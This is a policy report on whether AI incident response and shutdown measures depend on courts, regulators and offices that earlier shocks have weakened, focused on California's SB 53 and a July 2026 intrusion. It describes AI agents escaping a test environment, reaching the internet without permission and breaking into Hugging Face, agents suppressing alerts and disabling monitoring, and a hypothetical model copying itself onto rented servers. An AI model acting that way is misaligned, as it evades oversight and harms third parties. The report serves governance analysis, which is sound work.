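# Do AI safety measures depend on institutions that earlier disruptions have weakened?

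## What AI safety measures need from the institutions around them

AI safety measures are steps that companies and governments take to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm and to limit any harm that occurs. Some work within the AI system or the company that built it. Others depend on outside institutions and services, such as an office that reads incident reports, a court that issues orders, or a phone network that carries calls. Cyberattacks, blackouts, staff cuts and recessions affect these institutions and services, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The question is whether such disruptions have left them weaker than the safety measures require.

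*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has an unreleased model that copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud provider. The paper asks who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it would take to stop the model. In practice, the developer has to notice the problem and tell the government. An agency has to accept responsibility for it. Somebody with legal authority has to order the cloud provider to act, the order has to reach the provider, and staff there have to find the right machines and switch them off. The developer controls only the detection and reporting. The later steps are outside dependencies, meaning things a safety measure needs but does not itself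 provide.

### Which measures lean on outsiders

Training and built-in safeguards change the model itself, for instance by rewarding harmless answers or removing dangerous material from the training data. Monitoring by the developer means watching the model in use, filtering its inputs and outputs, and cutting off customers who misuse it. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell a public body about a serious event. Inspection lets outsiders test a model or check the developer's claims about it. Legal enforcement covers fines, court orders and prosecutions. Emergency shutdown stops a running system, either by the operator's choice or on the state's orders.

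The entries in the table come from reasoning about how each measure works. Nobody has measured them.

| Measure | Courts | Regulators | Networks and power | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and built-in safeguards | None | None, unless a law requires the safeguard | The developer's data centres | The developer's researchers | The developer's budget |
| Monitoring by the developer | Rarely | None | The developer's systems and its cloud provider's | The developer's reviewers, at all hours | The developer's budget |
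| Incident reporting | To penalise silence | An office that can read a report and act on it | A working channel between company and office | Officials who understand the report | Public budget |
| Inspection | To compel access if the developer refuses | A body with a right to inspect | Secure access to the model | Technical evaluators | Public budget or fees |
| Legal enforcement | Always | To investigate and supply evidence | Case files, email, court filing systems | Investigators, lawyers, judges | Public budget, often for years |
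| Emergency shutdown | If the operator refuses | If the system runs outside the developer's control | Contact with the operator and control of the machines | People on call at the developer, the cloud provider and the agency | Little at first, more if other services depend on the model |

Training and built-in safeguards need the least from outside institutions. If the power fails at a data centre, the model and the safeguards inside it stop together, which is a fairly safe way to fail. Monitoring needs little more, although a monitor can break while the model keeps running. What emergency shutdown needs depends on who hosts the model. A developer can turn off a model it hosts without asking anyone, but it has to go through the operator to shut down a copy on somebody else's computers. If anyone can download the model's weights, there is no single operator to contact.

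Even the inward-looking measures depend on one thing from outside, which is money. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list seven conditions under which techniques for making models safe could fail. The first is that developers cannot or will not bear the "safety tax", the performance or money lost in making a system safe. A recession or a collapse in investment would probably make that more likely.

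Built-in safeguards need little from outside institutions, but they cannot be relied on alone because they sometimes fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and obviously harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells readers to expect some incidents even with safeguards in place, and treats incident response (detecting a harmful event, reporting it, containing it and recovering) as a last pillar of risk management. Mengesha (2026) complains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' own safety policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed. Incident response measures, which depend most on outside institutions, are therefore needed when built-in safeguards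 have already failed.

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these measures, in laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting duties in all three assume that whoever receives a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. Inspection has even less institutional support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

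Some of the recipients are existing institutions with new duties. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that Spain set up a new agency to oversee the EU's AI Act, while Finland divided the work among its existing sectoral regulators. An existing regulator already has legal staff and offices, but any weakening it has suffered over the past decade also affects its oversight of AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts readiness, as of 31 August 2026, at only around one quarter for incident reporting and the sharing of near misses, around 40% for incident response and recovery, and under 30% for cross-border notification and joint exercises. These scores come from one assessment and are not the probability that a response would work.

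### What an earlier disruption takes away

If a cyberattack or a budget crisis hits one of these institutions before an AI incident, any of three things could be missing when the incident occurs.

The disruption could be a temporary outage, such as when the court's computers or the agency's phones go down and then come back. How much this matters depends on how long the safety measure can work without them. In *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Gillette, Fisher and colleagues explain that a water treatment plant with a large stock of chlorine can go without deliveries for a while, but its electric pumps stop as soon as the power does. Incident reporting is like the chlorine supply, because a report that arrives a day late is still useful, while emergency shutdown is like the pumps, because it has to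 work immediately. Gillette and colleagues also warn that harm generally does not grow in proportion to the length of an outage, so a two-day outage may do more or less than twice the harm of a one-day outage.

The weakening could be a lasting loss of capacity that remains after the disruption ends, because experienced staff have left, records are gone, or the budget has shrunk and not been restored. This can also happen without any single disaster. Gillette and colleagues describe how deregulation and mergers removed the spare capacity that used to absorb shocks in American infrastructure. An office in this state can still handle its routine work well, so the loss shows up only with the first hard case.

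Or an institution could still have its staff and equipment, but the staff could be busy with a flood or a bank run. This loss is the hardest to see from outside, because headcount and budget look the same as before. It is probably also the quickest to reverse, but somebody senior has to notice the AI incident and decide that it matters more.

This section distinguishes outages from staff losses because they need different remedies. Backup generators and paper forms help an agency during an outage, but they can't replace investigators it has lost.

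Engineers use the term "cascading failure" when a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several systems or safeguards at once. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines the term as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". This matters in reactor safety because three backup pumps add little protection if the same faulty part disables all three. Gillette and colleagues add the escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse, as when a burst pipe takes longer to mend because another disruption keeps the repair crew from getting through. An AI incident during a blackout would fit that description.

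Disrupted institutions rarely stop working entirely. More often their operation is degraded, meaning they continue with some normal systems, staff or information missing. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* lists degraded operation, alongside normal day-to-day running, as one of the states an infrastructure can be in. For AI safety measures, the practical question is often what an institution can still do in this state. A regulator working from personal mobile phones can perhaps still take an incident report, but it is much less clear whether it can find out which cloud provider is hosting a runaway model.

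### The arithmetic of a chain

In the example of the escaped model, the model keeps running unless all five steps work: the developer detects and reports the escape, an agency takes up the report, somebody with authority issues an order, the order reaches the cloud provider, and the provider's staff carry it out. If each step works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability *p*⁵. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

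If each of the five links works 95% of the time in normal conditions, the whole chain works with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and fails almost one time in four. If a shock lowers each link to 70%, which may not sound catastrophic for any single office, the chain works with probability 0.70⁵, or about 0.17.

If shocks fill 10% of the time, the chain's average reliability is 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.71, which is slightly below 0.77. But this is an average over all times, and the chain's reliability matters only when somebody needs it. The two are equal only if AI incidents are as likely in quiet times as during shocks, and they might be more likely during shocks. An attacker using AI could wait for a blackout, and a developer with half its staff unable to log in could miss a warning sign it would normally catch. If incidents are three times as likely during a shock, a quarter of them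 happen during shocks (0.3 out of 1.2), and the chain's reliability when it is needed falls to 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.17, or 0.62.

Five links may be too few. Mengesha and colleagues rated thirteen government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios. They found that some loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, required twelve of the thirteen at once, with no substitute for any of them. Multiplying twelve links at 0.95 each gives 0.54, and at 0.70 each gives about 0.01. This pilot study is thin evidence, since it covers 13 of 65 capabilities, the research team did the rating itself, and no capability got more than two ratings. It also assumes a "generically competent government" and leaves the condition of actual governments to a later audit, so it doesn't measure the effect of earlier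 disruptions.

Multiplying the links' reliabilities assumes that, within normal times and within a shock, one link's failure does not make another's more or less likely. Common-cause failures violate this assumption, but if each link's reliability stays the same, they make the chain more reliable than the multiplication suggests. Five links that each work 95% of the time form a chain that works about 77% of the time if they fail independently, but 95% of the time if they always fail together, because all the failures fall on the same days.

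Common causes of failure undermine backups. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time and any one of which would be enough. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten times. In a response chain, if each of the five links has a backup as good as the original, each pair works with probability 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, during a shock, which raises the chain's probability of working from 0.17 to 0.62. But if each backup fails whenever the original does, say because both phones use the same network, the backups add nothing and the probability stays at 0.17. A common cause can also add a way to fail that the 0.95 estimate left out, which makes the chain less reliable still.

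The figure of 0.17 is probably too pessimistic for a slow incident with cooperative companies, because real responses don't always need every link to work. A cloud provider might switch off the machines after one phone call from the developer, with no agency involved. People also retry, go around someone who isn't answering, or drive over with a printed order, so a failed link may only delay the response by a few hours. These workarounds help less when the operator refuses to cooperate or when a few hours is too long.

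### Who has argued that weak institutions raise AI risk

Several writers have made versions of this argument, but they mostly propose a mechanism and offer little evidence for it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to an AI catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger that an intact society would have survived causes a collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, AI has driven years of growing manipulation, device insecurity, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust created by earlier disinformation hinders efforts to restore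 order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is close to the question here, except that its earlier disruptions come from AI. The mechanism does not seem to require this, since a prosecutor's office that lost its files to ordinary criminals is in the same position as one that lost them to an AI system. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing to how tightly connected the modern world is, with COVID-19 as her example. The objection hardly matters for incident response, because a shutdown order can go missing without an agency collapsing. The larger problem is a lack of evidence. Kasirzadeh cites research on many of the individual harms, but leaves locating the critical thresholds and testing the model against historical data to future work. The most important step, from weakened institutions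 to a failed response, is therefore plausible but untested.

In their essay *Disempowerment spirals*, Raymond D and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe a tighter loop, in which an ongoing threat grows because it reduces the victim's capacity to respond to it. One of their examples is organised crime in a city, which intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, with each success making the next one easier. They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (doing it together). Losing telecommunications, they observe, would damage all three. They also note that the damage usually weakens responses to other threats too. HIV, for example, weakens the immune system in general, and patients die of infections that would otherwise have been minor.

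That last point is the useful one for AI safety measures, because it allows for an unrelated shock making an AI incident more likely. The full spiral is a stronger claim than this section needs. A ransomware gang that disables a court gains nothing from an AI incident six months later, so the two events don't form a loop, but the court is still weaker when the incident happens. The authors say they have no "tight argument" that most existential risk works this way. Their examples are analogies, and all of them are cases where the pattern took hold. They don't include cities that drove the gangs out, so they cannot show how often a weakened institution recovers.

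A third argument concerns starting conditions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could cause "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgement. Their argument starts from social systems that serve human preferences reasonably well. Someone could accept the process they describe but dispute that starting point, because the institutions that are supposed to notice and correct the drift may already have been in poor condition before AI arrived. If so, the decline would begin from a lower point and meet less resistance.

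There are data for this argument, unlike the other two, but they don't measure whether the state is able to respond to an AI incident. The share of American adults in the lowest band of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to the US National Center for Education Statistics. That might affect whether voters would demand a response, but it doesn't show whether an agency could mount one. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with the outcomes and concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites, the citizens generally lose. If they are right, the state is quite capable of acting but acts for a minority, which is a serious problem but nearly the opposite of incapacity.

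Rost comes closest to assessing the institutions themselves, rating six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria. One criterion is institutional resilience, which means having redundancy, avoiding single points of failure and getting worse gradually under stress instead of failing all at once. Rost rates none of the six as strong for resilience. American rules on sentencing algorithms, the EU's AI Act and international nuclear safeguards (included as a model for AI) are rated adequate. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices is rated strained, partly because of workforce cuts of about 15%. The UK's AI Security Institute is also rated strained, because it has no basis in legislation and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Developers' voluntary commitments are rated failing, because nobody outside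 the company takes over if its internal safety governance breaks down.

Rost says these ratings are one analyst's judgements, and the EU's "adequate" deserves particular caution because it rests on the number of overlapping bodies in the design, most of which were not yet operating in early 2026. The FDA rating is based on a real loss of staff, but Rost infers the strain from that loss and does not show that any review went wrong as a result. He also finds that the quality of institutional design seems to affect resilience more than it affects legitimacy. If other raters agree, that is mildly good news, because a legislature can give an agency a statutory footing or a second office much more easily than it can make people trust the agency.

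## California's frontier AI law and the offices that must act on it

California gave two existing offices statutory duties over AI in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in 2026. The law requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, but the law gives neither office the power to stop a model.

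California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

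### What a developer has to report

A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

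"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

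So unless the model has deceived its developer, the developer has nothing to report until somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous. In the earlier example of a model that copies itself onto rented computers, the developer would probably have no duty to report the escape if it hurt nobody and the model left through an unmonitored gap. If the model had used deception to get past the monitoring, the developer would have to decide, before any official saw the facts, whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased" risk.

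The legislature chose this narrow scope. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a September 2025 hearing, lists the changes that sponsors made to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited several kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

A developer's staff have to notice an incident before the developer can report it. Both of the act's reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so they never start if nobody does. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and they break the law if they don't follow that description. Smaller frontier developers have no framework duty. If the people who watch the logs have left, or the monitoring has broken, the developer will probably report nothing, and the state will be unable to tell this apart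 from a period without incidents.

This has already been a problem at a large developer. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, notes OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack days later, from the victim. The complaint also cites OpenAI's more recent disclosure, in the autumn, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

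SB 53 has two partial backups in case a developer misses a critical safety incident or doesn't report it. Members of the public, including a company under attack, can report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Employees can also go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but the act protects them from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The late amendments removed this protection for contractors. Winshell (2025) criticised those amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer on another team who discovers the problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

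### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to report it to an authority appropriate to the incident. That authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services.

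This loose wording is the closest the act comes to providing a backup recipient. California has hundreds of police forces, sheriffs and fire departments, and no single cyberattack is likely to disable them all. But most of them have no idea what to do with a report about a frontier model. The developer has to pick the right agency, and someone at that agency has to understand the report and know whom to call next. The act does not require the receiving agency to do anything, not even to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

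The ordinary report also requires little information. The reporting mechanism has to collect only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to collect where the model is running, which cloud provider hosts it, what the developer has done so far, or a phone number that is answered 24 hours a day. A developer can volunteer these details, but if it doesn't, an official who wants to act has to find them out first.

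### Inside the Office of Emergency Services

The office needs a channel for receiving reports, secure storage, and at least a few people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. The act requires it to review what developers send but sets no deadline for the review. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after it has "strongly" considered the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The act does not empower it to demand more information, inspect a developer or issue orders.

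If the office lacks qualified staff, no one will act on the reports it receives. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict those about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. This secrecy is sensible for documents that might describe how to break into an AI company, but it also means the office may lose most of its knowledge of the reports if two or three people leave. The first public sign of how the system is working should be an anonymised, aggregated summary, which the office must produce annually from 1 January 2027.

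SB 53 specifies no staff or budget for any of this. Its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The reporting duties have no such condition, so the office has to carry them out with whatever resources it has. At least one person there knows the subject well. Michael Chen joined the office after co-writing *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, with Singer, Ziosi and others.

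An emergency agency has advantages as a recipient because its staff are used to getting bad news at odd hours and know how to reach other agencies. But it is busiest during disasters. During a major wildfire, an AI report could sit unread because all the senior staff are dealing with the fire.

### Only one office can sue

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

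The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which a company can face it, and an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the committee analysis. The penalty section also applies only to large developers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report incidents too, but if it fails to, the Attorney General has to find another law to use.

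To win a penalty case, the Attorney General needs investigators who can work out what happened inside an AI company, lawyers to argue the case, evidence and a functioning court. The Office of Emergency Services will hold some of the evidence, because it receives incident reports, which it may forward but does not have to. If ransomware disabled the Attorney General's systems, as happened in Pennsylvania in 2025, penalty cases would stop. Whistleblower reports might stop too, because the same office is their main state recipient. This would be a common-cause failure, but a fairly mild one, because penalties work mainly when companies expect them, and a case that starts two months late can still end in a fine. Losing the office's few lawyers who understand AI would do worse and longer-lasting damage.

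The OpenAI lawsuit gives some idea of the effort involved. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026, almost four months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, and its first page lists eight lawyers besides him. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. According to Boone, OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found.

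The suit's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. The older laws are therefore a useful backup, and SB 53 expressly leaves them in place, but enforcing them requires the same lawyers and courts as enforcing SB 53.

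### What the act leaves out

SB 53 names no backup recipient for the 15-day report. It does not provide for extending a deadline when the developer's or the state's systems are down, and it does not require either office to keep a continuity plan, a written plan for carrying on its essential functions during a disruption.

The omission probably matters little for the 15-day report. If the reporting system is down for three days, a developer still has twelve days to report. Since the penalty depends on severity, the Attorney General also seems unlikely to seek much from a company that reported late because the state's website was broken. The legislature may also have reasonably assumed that an emergency agency already has continuity plans. The omission matters more for the 24-hour report, because a developer under attack may have lost its own email and phones.

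California's reporting rules could also come to depend on a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than California's. A developer can then comply with California's reporting rules by choosing to follow the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require reports to California. This spares companies from filing twice, but it could leave a federal agency as the only recipient of the reports. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, but those conditions concern the document's requirements and purpose, so the designation could stand even if the federal agency lost half its staff.

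Developers' frameworks could fill some of these gaps, but the act does not require them to. It lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company can cover all ten without naming the authority it would call or a substitute for that authority, and without saying what it would do if its monitoring staff were unavailable. None of the topics concerns the loss of a cloud provider, a gap that matters most if the model runs with one provider and the monitoring with another.

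Companies have a mild incentive to stay vague. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking a promise in its framework, and it avoids that risk for backups by promising nothing about them. Mengesha's complaint that developers' policies assume prevention will succeed fits this incentive. Adding an eleventh topic that requires each framework to list the outside bodies and services it relies on, and what happens without them, would cost companies very little.

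### The November 2026 recommendations

After the summer's incidents, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. It gave the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order listed four ideas to examine: placing independent verification organisations inside the large developers' labs, having such organisations check the developers' frameworks and risk assessments, requiring a "kill switch" that they continually test, and widening the definition of critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control incidents like those developers had recently reported. The last idea suggests that the governor's office doubted whether SB 53 already covered such incidents.

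The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the governor's office's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing the standards companies write for themselves. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

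None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The shorter deadline is a good idea, but it makes a reliable reporting channel much more important. A three-day outage would take up a fifth of a 15-day reporting period but outlast a 48-hour one. A wider definition will also bring in more reports, so the Office of Emergency Services will need more staff to sort them, including at weekends. If the legislature changes the deadline and the definition without funding more staff, the office could receive reports sooner but take longer to read them.

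Outside verification depends on organisations that California has not yet started to certify. The executive order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria under which these organisations can apply, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out a separate law that creates a registry of AI auditors. Auditors may also lack independence. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The panel behind the recommendations suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which would help with independence but give state officials more work.

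### Who would order a shutdown?

An emergency shutdown power needs someone to issue the order, ways to deliver and enforce it, and a court to hear the company's objections. The bill will have to settle each of these points, though the legislature will have guidance. Newsroom America quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, praising the report's detail on shutdown authorities.

The Office of Emergency Services seems the natural choice to issue the order, since it would already have the incident report and is used to working overnight. But it would need technical evaluators, whom SB 53 does not provide, to help it decide within hours, on incomplete evidence, whether a model is dangerous enough to switch off when hospitals or banks may be using it. The Attorney General has lawyers but would normally have to persuade a judge first. The Governor has the most authority but is one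 person, who may be unreachable. Whichever office gets the power, the law should name a deputy who can use it when the office-holder is unavailable.

SB 53 does little to prepare for delivering a shutdown order. Each developer's transparency report must include a way to contact the company, but a contact form on a website would presumably satisfy that. Delivering a shutdown order requires named people on call at the developer, substitutes for them, and a second way to reach them if the usual network is down. The order may also need to reach a cloud provider, and SB 53 puts no duties on cloud providers.

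According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. This helps because a court there can order a local company to turn off machines it controls anywhere. The state has much less power over a copy of the model hosted by a provider in another country, or even another state.

Enforcement will be hard because the shutdown power is intended, as Lost Coast Outpost describes it, for cases in which a company refuses to act. A company willing to defy an order during an emergency will not change its mind over a $1 million penalty, so the state would need a court order backed by contempt proceedings and, as a last resort, police officers accompanied by someone who knows which machines to disconnect. The power is less useful when a company agrees to shut its model down but can't. The proposed demonstrations of shutdown ability are meant to address that problem,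 and they should work reasonably well for models on the developer's own machines, but they would show little about whether the developer could shut down a copy that has escaped.

Finally, a company that thinks a shutdown order is mistaken will want a judge to review it quickly. A dangerous model could run for weeks if the order lapses while the company appeals, but if the order stays in force and the courts are slow, everyone who relied on a harmless model loses access to it. SB 53's whistleblower chapter lets a superior court grant temporary relief on a showing of reasonable cause, and that relief continues during an appeal. The legislature could copy this procedure for shutdown orders and add a deadline for a full hearing. It would also need to plan for outages of the court's filing system, when nobody could lift a mistaken order or enforce a correct one.

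### New York, Illinois and the EU

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, much shorter than SB 53's, and creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, also had a 72-hour deadline, along with annual audits and a regulatory board, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). New York's new office can draw on the department's experience as a regulator, but it is also exposed to whatever happens to the department. A banking crisis, for example, would compete for the attention of the department's senior people.

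The EU's reporting deadline depends on the harm. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, a first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Setting deadlines by urgency is sensible, but the shortest one applies when power or communications may have failed and a report is hardest to send.

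The Commission also has the powers that California is still discussing. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, while California can recover at most $1 million per violation. But stopping a running system within the hour requires much more of officials than withdrawing a product from the market.

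### The case for the law as it stands

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way for legislators to learn. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, and rules written too late may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, while requiring them to disclose the evidence and allowing government to check their claims. Legislators can then write stricter rules with better information. The report discloses that two people involved in it have since moved to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI.

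If the act's purpose is to gather evidence, it has fewer ways to fail than a law with more ambitious duties, and most of the weaknesses above look less serious. A report is still evidence if it reaches the Office of Emergency Services a week late or if an official reads it only after the wildfire is out. Some of the act's duties hardly need the state. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, so journalists, researchers and competitors can read them and notice when a developer breaks a commitment, even while state offices are offline.

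There is also a political argument for SB 53. Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, while SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and had Anthropic's support. Amending SB 53 is easier than enacting a more ambitious bill, and the November recommendations build directly on SB 53.

However, the definition of "critical safety incident" is a weak point in the evidence argument. Near misses are usually the most plentiful evidence in any safety field, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report them, apart from some cases of deception. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders also can't yet tell how much the state has learned through the act rather than through the companies' own announcements and the news. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues seem to accept part of this criticism, since they write that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the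 government, and they describe SB 53 as a first step.

Their defence also applies only to the current law, because disclosure can wait until an office recovers. Shutdown orders can't wait, and 48-hour reports mostly can't either. If California adopts the recommendations, it will therefore need to fund the offices as well as add powers to the statute.

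## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and who responded

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, a week before anyone connected it to OpenAI. Neither company has reported a blackout, ransomware attack or staff shortage at the time, so the incident is a useful baseline for how a response goes without other disruptions.

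### From the first warning to disclosure

The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying OpenAI technical report. The two clock times come from Hugging Face's longer technical timeline, which the IT company noze summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

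| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a test of hacking ability; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and restarts its hacking tests |
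| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| 11 July (Saturday) | Agents break into Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face's security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
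| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and OpenAI links its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face took about two days, mostly over a weekend, to cut the agents off once they were inside its production servers. According to noze, about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Several security tools raised alerts, but nobody prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was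 the weak point.

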